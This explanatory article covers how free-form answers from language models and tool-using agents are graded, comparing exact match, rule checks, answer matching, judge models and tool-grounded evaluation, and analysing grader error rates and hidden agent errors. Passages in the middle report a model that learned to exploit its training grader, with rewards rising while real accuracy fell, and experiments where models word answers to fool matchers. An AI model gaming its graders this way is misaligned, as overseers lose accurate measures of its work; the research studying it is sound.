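# Why free-form answers from language models are hard to verify, and how tool-grounded evaluation checks them

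## What it takes to verify a free-form answer

A free-form answer is one that a language model writes in its own words instead of choosing from a fixed list of options. Most everyday uses of language models produce free-form answers, such as a summary of a contract, the cause of a software fault, or a sentence giving tomorrow's temperature. Verifying an answer means establishing whether it is correct. People who build or buy these systems may have to verify thousands of answers, so they leave much of the work to programs or a second model. Verification is hard because a correct answer can take many forms, and an incorrect one can read just as smoothly, with its mistake in a step that the text leaves out.

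### Agents, traces and graders

A language model by itself only produces text. Its knowledge ends with its training data, and it struggles to get current information or calculate exactly. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual remedy, which is to connect the model to tools. A *tool* is a program outside the model, such as a search engine, a database or a simulator. A *tool call* is a request to run that program with stated arguments, such as asking a weather service for the forecast with "London" as the city. An *agent* is a language model that works in steps and can call tools before it answers. In the widely used ReAct design, the model writes a thought about what to do next, requests an action and reads the resulting observation. It repeats these steps until it writes a final answer.

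The model writes a tool call as text, and the software around it, called the *harness*, extracts the call, runs it and returns the result to the model. The harness also records the agent's steps, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer in a *trace*. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from an evaluation harness, which assigns the tasks and adds up the grades.

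A *grader* is anything that marks an answer right or wrong, whether a person, a program or a model. A *check* is a program that returns pass or fail by a fixed rule. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but Anthropic warns that they tend to reject valid answers in forms the programmer did not expect. A *judge model* is a language model used as a grader. It copes better with varied wording, but its verdicts can change from one run to the next and need calibration against those of human experts, who cost too much for routine use.

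Graders also differ in what they check. A booking agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. Hu and colleagues describe a related shift in benchmarks across the field, from testing whether a tool call had valid syntax and arguments to testing whether the agent completed the whole task.

### Grading as a question about a set

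Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, state the grading problem compactly. A model $F$ receives a question $Q$ and returns a response $R = F(Q)$, which is one string out of the set $S$ of all strings of finite length. The strings that answer the question correctly form a subset $A_Q \subseteq S$. To grade the response is to decide whether

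$$R \in A_Q.$$

The definition presupposes that every response is either correct or not, so questions of taste fall outside it.

Suppose the question asks for the two-letter country code of Switzerland, in capitals and with nothing else. Then $A_Q$ has one member, "CH". The grader can store that string and compare it with the response character by character, as older reading-comprehension benchmarks such as SQuAD do.

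If the prompt doesn't tell the model to reply with the code "and with nothing else", the set of correct answers grows. "The code is CH" is now correct, and so are countless paraphrases that nobody can list in advance. A single value can also be written in infinitely many ways (1/2, 0.5, 3/6), although a program that applies the rules of algebra can often determine whether two expressions are equal. Rounding depends on convention. Anthropic reports that one benchmark's grader penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was 96.124991…. Units matter too, because the same distance is a different number in miles than in kilometres.

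In all these cases, exact comparison treats one member of $A_Q$ as the whole set, so it rejects other correct answers. A looser comparison can accept wrong answers. For example, a grader that accepts any response containing "CH" will also accept "CHE", Switzerland's three-letter code.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty by having the model pick the correct answer from several options, so grading only requires comparing its choice with a single stored option. But picking an answer is a different skill from producing one, and Chandak and colleagues found that a model can often learn to identify the correct option without seeing the question.

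### Matching and verifying

Nobody can list $A_Q$ for most questions, so a grader needs another way to decide whether a response $R$ belongs to it. In *matching*, the grader uses a reference answer $a$, which is a stored answer it treats as correct, and checks whether $R$ means the same as $a$ in the context of the question, written $R \equiv a$ given $Q$. In *verifying*, the grader uses only the question and the response to check whether $R \in A_Q$.

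A perfect matcher still gives wrong verdicts unless the reference is correct and every correct answer is equivalent to it. If the question is "Name a prime number above 100" and the reference is 101, a matcher will reject 103, which is also correct. Chandak and colleagues therefore restricted their human grading study to questions with only one correct answer, not counting paraphrases.

Either matching an answer to a reference or verifying it without one can be the easier task. To match an answer to "What is the sum of the first 1,000 prime numbers?" against the reference 3,682,913, a grader removes the commas and compares two numbers. Without the reference, the grader has to answer the question itself by finding the thousand primes and adding them up. Chandak and colleagues confirmed against human grades that a judge model benefits greatly from seeing a reference on questions like this,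 which have one right answer that takes knowledge or work to reach.

Now suppose the task is to produce a graph that contains a cycle. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. A cycle is a route along different edges that returns to its starting point. A program can easily verify the answer by following the edges outward from each vertex and reporting a cycle as soon as an unused edge leads back to a vertex it has already visited. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

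Matching runs into trouble at once. If the reference is a triangle and the response is a square, the response is correct but not equivalent to the reference, and no finite list of references covers every graph with a cycle. Even the comparison with a single reference can be demanding, because the response may be the same graph with its vertices in a different order or under different names. The grader then has to look for a one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of the vertices of graph $X$ with those of graph $Y$ such that

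$$uv \in E(X) \iff \pi(u)\pi(v) \in E(Y),$$

where $E$ denotes the set of edges. This is the graph isomorphism problem. Chandak and colleagues call it NP-hard, which is too strong, since nobody has proved that. Nobody has found a general polynomial-time algorithm for it either. The best bound for graphs with $n$ vertices is now $n^{O(\log n)}$, which Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, proved; it grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. For the small graphs that a model is likely to write out, a computer makes the comparison quickly, and the missing references are the more serious obstacle.

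### How graders err

A *false acceptance* passes a wrong answer, and a *false rejection* fails a right one. Two conditional probabilities measure how often a grader avoids each error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the standard definitions from medical and survey statistics to judge models:

$$q_1 = \Pr(\text{grader passes} \mid \text{answer is right}), \qquad q_0 = \Pr(\text{grader fails} \mid \text{answer is wrong}).$$

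The *true positive rate* $q_1$, or sensitivity, is the share of right answers that the grader passes. The *true negative rate* $q_0$, or specificity, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The grader therefore fails a share $1 - q_1$ of right answers (false rejections) and passes a share $1 - q_0$ of wrong ones (false acceptances). Both rates are needed to assess a grader, because one that passes everything has a perfect true positive rate but a true negative rate of zero.

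These errors distort scores in a predictable way. If an agent is right on a share $\theta$ of its tasks, the expected share that the grader passes is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

The product $q_1\theta$ is the share of answers that are right and accepted, and the remainder is the share that are wrong but accepted. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge model that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. With that judge, an agent that is right 20% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 42%, more than double its true accuracy. An agent that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The score matches the true accuracy at 75%, and is too high below that point and too low above it.

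Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for the true accuracy, which gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The correction fails when $q_0 + q_1 = 1$, because the grader then passes right and wrong answers equally often. It also requires a sample of answers with trustworthy grades, usually human ones, to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$.

Fixed programs make both kinds of error too. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) traces many false rejections to people who base a check on their own solution, so that it fails other correct approaches. One such check tests for Pandas, a Python library for data tables, though the task never asked for it. *VerifierBench* (2026) measures a check's true positive rate on the reference solution and valid variants of it, and its true negative rate on ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks. Including attacks matters because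 a check that catches every ordinary mistake may still pass an answer written to fool it.

### Five answers about the weather in London

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent with a weather tool for the day's high in London in Fahrenheit. The tool lists the high as 18 °C, so the right answer is 18 × 9/5 + 32 = 64.4 °F.

| Final answer | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "64.4 °F" | Called the tool for London | Right |
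| "about 64 degrees" | Called the tool for London | Right, unless the task demanded a decimal place |
| "the high in London will be 61 °F" | Called the tool for Manchester | Wrong |
| "64.4 °F" | Made no tool call | Right value; acceptable only if the task did not demand a reading from the tool |
| "18 °C" | Called the tool for London | Right temperature; acceptable only if the task did not insist on Fahrenheit |

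The set-up resembles one in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026). In some runs of that study, the harness replaced one argument of the agent's first tool call with a wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London, before the tool ran.

"About 64 degrees" is a sensible reply to someone choosing a coat, but whether it passes a check depends on the tolerance. Gurram allows a difference of one degree, so 64 °F passes against a reference value of 64.4 °F (18 °C). The human graders in the study by Chandak and colleagues allowed a relative error of 1%. The answer passes that test in Fahrenheit, where it is 0.6% away from the reference, but fails if the grader converts to Celsius first, because 17.8 is 1.2% away from 18. Relative error depends on each scale's arbitrary zero point, so an absolute tolerance in a stated unit is safer for temperatures.

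The sentence about 61 °F is wrong on any reading of the task, but you can't tell from its wording. A high of 16 °C in Manchester would produce it, since that converts to 60.8 °F. If Manchester had also reached 18 °C, the same mistaken call would have produced "64.4 °F", and a grader that checked only the number would have passed it.

Graders disagree about whether to accept "18 °C" when the user asked for Fahrenheit. Gurram accepts unit conversions, so the answer would pass. Chandak and colleagues told their annotators to be strict about differences in format, which suggests they would reject it. The answer is true, but the user still has to convert it, so a task author who cares about the unit should say so in the task and make the check enforce it.

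The hardest case is an agent that answers "64.4 °F" without calling the tool. It may have made a lucky guess, or the number may have been in its instructions. The text is identical to an answer that followed a proper call, so a grader that reads only the text must give both the same verdict. If the task requires a reading from the tool, the grader also needs the trace, and the set of acceptable responses becomes a set of acceptable pairs of answer and trace.

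Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee. Flynt (2026), however, argues in *GroundEval* that a true answer can still be invalid if the agent skipped a required search or used evidence it was not allowed to see. The two positions are compatible if the task requires particular evidence without prescribing the order of steps.

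There is a strong case for requiring evidence when an agent reports a day's weather, since an agent that guesses today's high correctly will probably get tomorrow's wrong. Requiring a tool call would be pointless for a fact that the model can be expected to know, so *ToolFailBench* (2026) includes control tasks that the model should answer directly. On tasks that do need a tool, it makes the returned values differ from what a model would have memorised, so that answers from memory can be detected.

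### Tool-grounded evaluation

*Tool-grounded evaluation* means grading an answer by what tools return or record, instead of by its wording. *AgriWorld* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions about crops and fields when a program can determine the answer. It pairs each question with a reference program, which computes the expected result from the data, and a checker. The checker takes the agent's answer and the intermediate results from its tools, then returns pass or fail with a list of violations. For the London question, the reference program would call the weather tool for London, convert 18 °C to 64.4 °F and pass that number to the checker. The checker would extract the temperature and unit from the agent's answer and compare them with the reference, within the task's tolerance. If the task requires a tool reading, the checker would also search the trace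 for a successful call with London as the city. The grade depends on the weather record and the checker's rules, so an error in either can make it wrong.

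## Comparing an answer with a reference text

Gurram notes that evaluators usually score a tool-using agent by comparing its final answer with a stored text, without using the tools' own records. These graders differ in how much variation they allow. Exact match allows almost none, hand-written rules allow the variations their programmer foresaw, and a language model can recognise paraphrases that nobody listed in advance. A language model can also grade without a reference text. Allowing more variation usually reduces false rejections, but it can also let more wrong answers through.

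### Exact match and word overlap

*Exact match* compares an answer with the reference character by character, usually after capitals, punctuation and articles are removed. SQuAD (2016) uses this method, which suited the test because each right answer was a phrase from a given passage. Exact match takes almost no compute, always gives the same result for the same answer, and rarely marks a wrong answer as correct. It is still a good choice when the right answer can be written in only one way, as with an order number.

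Chat models seldom reply in bare phrases, and exact match has no notion of meaning. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, give the example of "nuclear weapon" and "atomic bomb", which it treats as different answers. Because current models write long replies, they relaxed the test to *containment*, which passes any answer with the reference somewhere inside it. Containment needs a length limit, or a model could pass by repeating the whole source passage. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) allows an answer up to five times as long as the reference, or fifteen tokens longer if that is more. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

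Another way to relax exact match is to give partial credit for shared words. If the response has $|R|$ words, the reference has $|a|$ words and they share $c$ of them, the *token F1* score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{|R| + |a|}.$$

Suppose the reference for the London question is "64.4 °F". The wrong answer, "the high in London will be 61 °F", has eight words when split at spaces and shares only "°F" with the reference. It scores 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.2. The acceptable answer "about 64 degrees" shares no words with the reference and scores 0. Both answers fail if the pass mark is high, such as the 0.8 in *Confidence scores*.

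BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), older measures for translations and summaries, count the word sequences an answer shares with the reference and agree only weakly with human judgement. BERTScore (2020) compares numerical representations of words in context, so synonyms count as similar. When Badshah and Sajjad graded Llama 3.1 70B's answers on one dataset, its accuracy was 42.3% by containment and 63.0% by BERTScore. But BERTScore agreed less well with human graders on individual answers than containment did, because it passed more wrong ones.

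Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured the trade-off between exact match and containment on 141 short factual answers that people had graded. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones. Extra references also help. SQuAD's validation questions average 1.7 distinct references each, and in *Confidence scores* the share of answers marked correct fell from 81% to 74% when the grader used only one.

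### Rules for mathematical equivalence

In mathematics, a program can parse two expressions and test whether they are equal, instead of only comparing their spelling. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-source grading programs on 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. One program mostly compares strings, and the other two parse LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas. The paper treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these agreed closely with human annotators' verdicts on a sample of 1,000 responses.

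When the rules graded answers from a strong reasoning model, their *precision* was above 99%, so almost every answer they passed was right. Their true positive rate, or *recall*, averaged only 86%, so they failed about one correct answer in seven. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest of the four datasets. On a separate set of general science questions, one of the graders that parse LaTeX accepted only 47% of the correct answers. Rules miss equivalences that depend on context, such as 0.5π and 90° for an angle, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

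False rejections also became more common as the models under test grew stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve, because the rules often misjudge answers to those problems. A leaderboard that relies on such rules therefore understates the scores of the best models most.

A language model can recover some of these answers by reviewing only those that the rules reject. This hybrid design raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. Huang and colleagues then used the graders' verdicts as rewards in *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn rewards. The model trained with the hybrid grader averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the model trained with rules alone.

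Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model grader, which raised its recall on answers that the rules had rejected from 49% to 62%. But the model being trained with this grader learned to exploit it. After about 450 training steps, the model's rewards surged while its real accuracy, as GPT-4o measured it, declined. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up when a model optimises against it. With a different grader, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, rewards and real accuracy did not diverge. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules where both their precision and recall are high, and a hybrid elsewhere.

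### Answer matching by a model

In answer matching, a language model compares the response with the reference. Chandak and colleagues prompted the model to require at least as much information in the response as in the reference, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Two numbers match if they differ by less than 1% of their mean. The method suits questions with one right answer that can be phrased in many ways.

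To test how well it works, Chandak and colleagues compared several graders with verdicts they had reason to trust. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they graded Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest level and treated a rule-based library's verdicts as correct. Such rules wrongly reject some correct answers, though fewer from weaker models like this one. MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, are multiple-choice tests, so the researchers hid the options from the model and used the correct one as the reference.

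No program can reliably grade responses to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses on each test, using web search and calculators. The responses came from four models. The final comparison covered the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that had a single right answer and made sense without the answer options.

Simple percentage agreement would mislead here. If 70% of the answers are right, a grader that passes everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore report *Scott's π*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

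$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2.$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p$ and $q$ are the shares of answers that the two graders pass. Perfect agreement gives π = 1. For the grader that passes everything, $p = 1$ and $q = 0.7$, so $P_e = 0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. This gives π = (0.7 − 0.745) / 0.255 ≈ −0.18, which is worse than chance. The more common *Cohen's κ* sets $P_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, which gives κ = 0 for this grader. Chandak and colleagues avoid κ because, at a fixed level of agreement, it rises as the two graders' pass rates diverge.

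On MATH, the graders agreed with the rule-based library as follows:

| Grader | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters), matching against the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), matching against the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, judging without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model accepting or rejecting each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

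The small matcher did far better than a judge model roughly 400 times its size that had no reference. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, matchers also agreed with the human graders nearly as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and the larger recent matchers reached that level. Judge models without a reference did worse, and over 80% of the strongest judge's errors were wrong answers that it accepted as correct.

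Matching an answer against a reference tends to be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared human raters with a model grader that had official reference answers to legal questions. The grader failed 15% of the answers that the raters called correct and passed only 3% of those they called incorrect. It tended to fail answers that were true but less specific than the reference.

Graders also differ in the kinds of errors they make. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on nearly 4,000 expert-level science and mathematics questions. The most accurate grader, a model trained for grading, gave the right verdict on 91% of answers but recognised only 85% of the correct ones. A general-purpose model recognised 94% of the correct answers but accepted more wrong ones, so it gave the right verdict on only 84% of answers overall. The results also depended on whether the grader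 saw the full response or only its final answer, so a published accuracy figure may not hold in a different set-up.

### Why multiple choice is no way out

Multiple-choice answers can be graded without a matcher, but on MATH these grades agreed poorly with the grades for free-form answers. In about 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option for a problem it had failed to solve without the options.

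Chandak and colleagues tested how well a model could pick the correct option without seeing the question. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone and then tried it on held-out items. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where chance is 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong options, written by GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder, but the method beat chance by more there than on the original MMLU, where it scored 39% and chance is 25%. In one item about a change in entropy, nine of the ten options carry the unit J/K, and the correct option is just "0". The model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a dataset made by filtering an older test to reduce this kind of flaw.

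These figures show what a model could exploit, and a model that sees the question may not rely on such clues. Even so, the multiple-choice format changes the ranking of models. It also hides room for improvement, because scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points when models had to produce their own answers. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they can see options. However, when Chandak and colleagues converted old tests, they had to remove more than half of the questions because those questions depended on the options.

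### Judge models without a reference

Without a reference, a judge model has to establish the truth for itself. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. A program computed each correct answer from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems built on the same small model produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded them under three conditions:

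| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Cohen's κ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer and tolerance | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Passages and query logs that the system had retrieved | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Nothing | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The retrieved passages hardly helped, because eight excerpts cannot confirm a median over hundreds of devices. Many of these questions are close to a worst case for a judge, since nobody could answer them by reading. The study also shows that a judge can estimate overall accuracy well while misgrading many individual answers. With the passages, the judge put overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. It accepted only 66.8% of the correct answers but also accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and these errors nearly cancelled (0.204 × 0.668 + 0.796 × 0.089 ≈ 0.21).

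The errors do not cancel out for every system. One of the six could query the database, and it was right 52.6% of the time. Without a reference, the judge marked 46.6% of that system's wrong answers as correct and estimated its accuracy at 66.4%. Two smaller judge models did worse. Both gave the top rank to the system that answered from memory, which was right only 4.2% of the time.

Flynt reports a single case with the same pattern. An agent concluded that a page in a company's documentation had never been created, but it had not opened the page that would have proved it wrong. Two frontier models that saw only the question and the agent's fluent reply scored the reply 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1.

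A judge without a reference can still be the better choice for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summaries and translations. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that when there was one acceptable answer, a reference raised a judge's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. When the judge had to find errors in summaries, a reference led it to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. For open-ended tasks, Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, or running the output if it is code.

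### Correct answers that the reference omits

Reference lists often omit correct answers. EVOUNA is a public dataset of answers to short factual questions, marked correct or incorrect based on reference lists. Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts behind a sample and estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are correct. The opposite error was much rarer, at about 4% of the answers marked correct.

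This lopsidedness can distort decisions as well as scores. Suppose a developer must choose between two rules for estimating how likely an answer is to be correct. The usual yardstick is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the estimate and the verdict (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. For one correct answer in the study, rule A gave 0.72 and rule B gave 1.00. With the true verdict, A scores 0.28² ≈ 0.08 and B scores 0, so B wins. Exact match marked the answer wrong, and with that verdict A scores 0.72² ≈ 0.52 and B scores 1, so A wins. Feng and colleagues derive the general form:

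$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -2\sum_i w_i\,(p_{ai} - p_{bi})(s_i - Y_i).$$

$\Delta$ is rule A's Brier score minus rule B's, computed with either the grader's verdicts $s_i$ or the true verdicts $Y_i$. For answer $i$, $p_{ai}$ and $p_{bi}$ are the two rules' estimates, and $w_i$ is the answer's weight. A grading error has no effect on $\Delta$ when the two rules give the same estimate for that answer, and a false rejection always favours the rule with the lower estimate.

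In a pilot study, rules selected using exact match scored 0.239 points better than the model's stated confidence when exact match graded the answers, but 0.103 points worse when people graded them. With these rules instead of stated confidence, a system that accepted only answers with estimates of at least 0.8 would have accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the rules were only 0.017 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

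Their remedy, FactForm, trusts the reference when the answer matches it and looks for other evidence when it does not. A language model first writes Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short note with sources. The answer plays no part in the search, so it cannot steer the evidence. A judge model then fills in a form with five fields:

- whether the response commits to an answer
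- how the answer relates to the references
- whether the note supports it
- whether the judge's own knowledge supports it
- whether it contains a material error

A program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1. An answer that matches a reference gets 1. Any other answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. The judge's own knowledge counts only when the note doesn't address the answer. A material error reduces the result to a quarter of its value. The judge's overall estimate that the answer is correct has a 10% weight in the final score.

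Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with eight other graders on new EVOUNA answers, using human verdicts on 384 of them. The *strict error* is the average amount by which correct answers fall short of a score of 1, and the *lenient error* is the average score of wrong answers:

| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
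| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| Answer matching, pass or fail | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

FactForm accepts some correct answers that plain matching rejects, but it also accepts more wrong ones, sometimes because of a loosely worded note. It also costs about four times as much per answer. Plain matching was more accurate on answers already marked correct in EVOUNA. The extra evidence may therefore not be worth paying for where references are complete and current, and filling the gaps in a reference list benefits every later run of the test.

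### When a matcher ignores or misreads the reference

Even a complete reference helps only if the matcher follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and had thirteen models grade answers against them. The models were supposed to pass any answer that agreed with the false reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it failed answers that matched the reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. This weakness matters most when a reference records something that changed after the matcher's training, such as who holds an office. It may occasionally lead a matcher to pass a correct answer that a faulty answer key would fail, but not reliably.

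A model might also word a wrong answer so that a matcher accepts it. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming the Answer Matcher* by having models write padded, vague or contradictory answers. These generally scored lower than plain answers, except with the smallest matcher on one dataset. Pass-or-fail verdicts were more robust than scores with partial credit. The attacks used fixed instructions that did not adapt to the matcher, which may be why the result is more reassuring than what Huang and colleagues found with graders used in training.

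### The five London answers

The graders give different verdicts on the London answers even when the reference, "64.4 °F", is correct. The loose text test in the table below is one that Gurram examined. It passes an answer if the first 20 characters of the reference appear among the answer's first 200, or if the answer contains any of the reference's first three words of more than three characters. The number rule converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, assumes Fahrenheit when the unit is missing and allows a difference of one degree. The answer-matching verdicts are those implied by the instructions in Chandak and colleagues' prompt, but a real model might not follow those instructions.

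| Final answer | Exact match | Loose text test | Number rule | Answer matching | Judge without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "64.4 °F", after a call for London | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Can only guess |
| "about 64 degrees" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Can only guess |
| "the high in London will be 61 °F", after a call for Manchester | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Can only guess |
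| "64.4 °F", with no tool call | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Can only guess |
| "18 °C" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass, unless the task insists on Fahrenheit | Can only guess |

Some benchmarks store a description of the task where the answer should be. In the test sample that Gurram examined, no reference contained a value that was not already in the user's request. With the reference "Weather analysis for London", the results change:

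| Grader | Result for the five answers |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Fails all five |
| Loose text test | Passes only the wrong answer, because it contains the word "London" |
| Number rule | Finds no number to compare |
| Answer matching | Has no temperature to match, so it cannot separate 64.4 °F from 61 °F |
| Judge without a reference | Can still only guess |

A proper reference value fixes most of these problems, but only the trace can show that the model gave the fourth answer without the necessary tool call. And when a grader correctly fails "61 °F", its verdict doesn't show that the temperature came from Manchester.

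## Finding the hidden step that made an answer wrong

To fix the weather agent, someone first has to trace its answer of 61 °F back to its choice of Manchester. That choice is a *latent intermediate step*, a choice or result that the answer depends on but does not state. *Failure attribution* means identifying the earliest step whose error caused the task to fail. It is harder than grading because a trace can contain several mistakes, some of them harmless, and the one that made the answer wrong may look like a normal step.

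### What a one-line answer leaves out

Even a single temperature depends on half a dozen hidden steps. The table shows how each could go wrong in the London example. Only London's high of 18 °C comes from the example's weather record, and the other readings are made up.

| Hidden step | Mistake | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which entity to look up | London, Ontario, with a high of 25 °C | "77 °F" |
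| Which argument to pass | "Manchester", with a high of 16 °C | "61 °F" |
| Which date to use | Tomorrow, with a high of 20 °C | "68 °F" |
| Which value to read from the output | The low of 11 °C instead of the high | "52 °F" |
| Which unit to assume | Fahrenheit, so the agent skips the conversion | "18 °F" |
| How to convert | Double the number and add 30 | "66 °F" |

Only "18 °F" would strike a reader as odd. The rest are ordinary weather.

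Longer tasks give a model more chances to make mistakes. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) annotated 148 traces of agents that researched questions on the web or fixed software bugs, and found 841 errors, about 5.7 per trace. Their error categories include choosing the wrong tool, misreading a tool's output, retrieving poor information and misunderstanding the problem. They also cover faults outside the model, such as a missing password or a service that refuses further requests.

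A wrong argument is especially easy to miss because the tool may accept it. The annotation rules in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore cover arguments that return an incorrect result as well as those that make the call fail. The Manchester error runs through the trace like this:

1. The user asks for the day's high in London in Fahrenheit.
2. The agent calls the weather tool with "Manchester" as the city.
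3. The tool returns 16 °C, which is correct for Manchester.
4. The agent converts this to 60.8 °F and rounds it to 61.
5. The agent writes "the high in London will be 61 °F", taking the city's name from the question.

Only the argument in step 2 is wrong. "Manchester" is a valid city, so the call passes a format check. The arithmetic is right, and the final number matches what the tool returned. To catch the error, a check has to compare the city in the call with the city in the question.

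### How small error rates compound

Suppose a task takes $N$ steps, each of which is right with probability $p$, and any error ruins the answer. If errors occur independently and the agent never repairs one, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = p^N.$$

If an agent has an independent 98% chance of getting each step right, it gets all 20 steps of a task right with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so it fails a third of its tasks. With 50 steps, it succeeds only 36% of the time. To succeed on 90% of 20-step tasks, it would have to get 99.5% of its steps right.

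Real agents don't reliably satisfy either assumption. Errors aren't independent if seeing its own earlier mistakes makes a model more likely to make new ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. The paper's manual analysis found a similar pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a text-based household simulation. These are rough estimates because people can disagree about whether a step was correct.

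When errors cluster, the simple formula overestimates the share of runs that contain an error. An average error rate of 2% over 20 steps means 0.4 errors per run. Independent errors would affect 33% of runs, but errors in groups of four would affect only 10%. The calculation needs the probability that each step is right given that all the earlier ones were, and an average over all steps doesn't supply that.

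Recovery also raises the success rate. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors has an effective error rate of 1% per step and succeeds on 82% of 20-step tasks. The trace often contains the information an agent needs to notice an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover.

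### One wrong argument, planted on purpose

Gurram planted a single hidden error in agents' runs to measure the damage it caused. The agents used simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In the affected runs, the harness intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that the tool would still accept: another city, another patient's identifier, a date 180 days away, a related drug or an event that didn't exist. The harness made this change after the agent had written the call, so the agent could correct the error only by noticing that the result looked wrong and calling the tool again.

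Each model also attempted the same task without interference. Comparing the two runs gives the effect of the wrong argument as a *risk difference*:

$$\mathrm{RD} = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{argument replaced}) - \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{clean run}).$$

A rule-based validator, which checks the trace as well as the answer, scored 1,085 such pairs from seven models. The error rate rose from 52.4% in the clean runs to 74.5% in the runs with the planted error, an increase of 22.0 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). The clean run succeeded in 516 pairs, and in 286 of those (55%) the run with the planted error failed. In 47 pairs, only the clean run failed.

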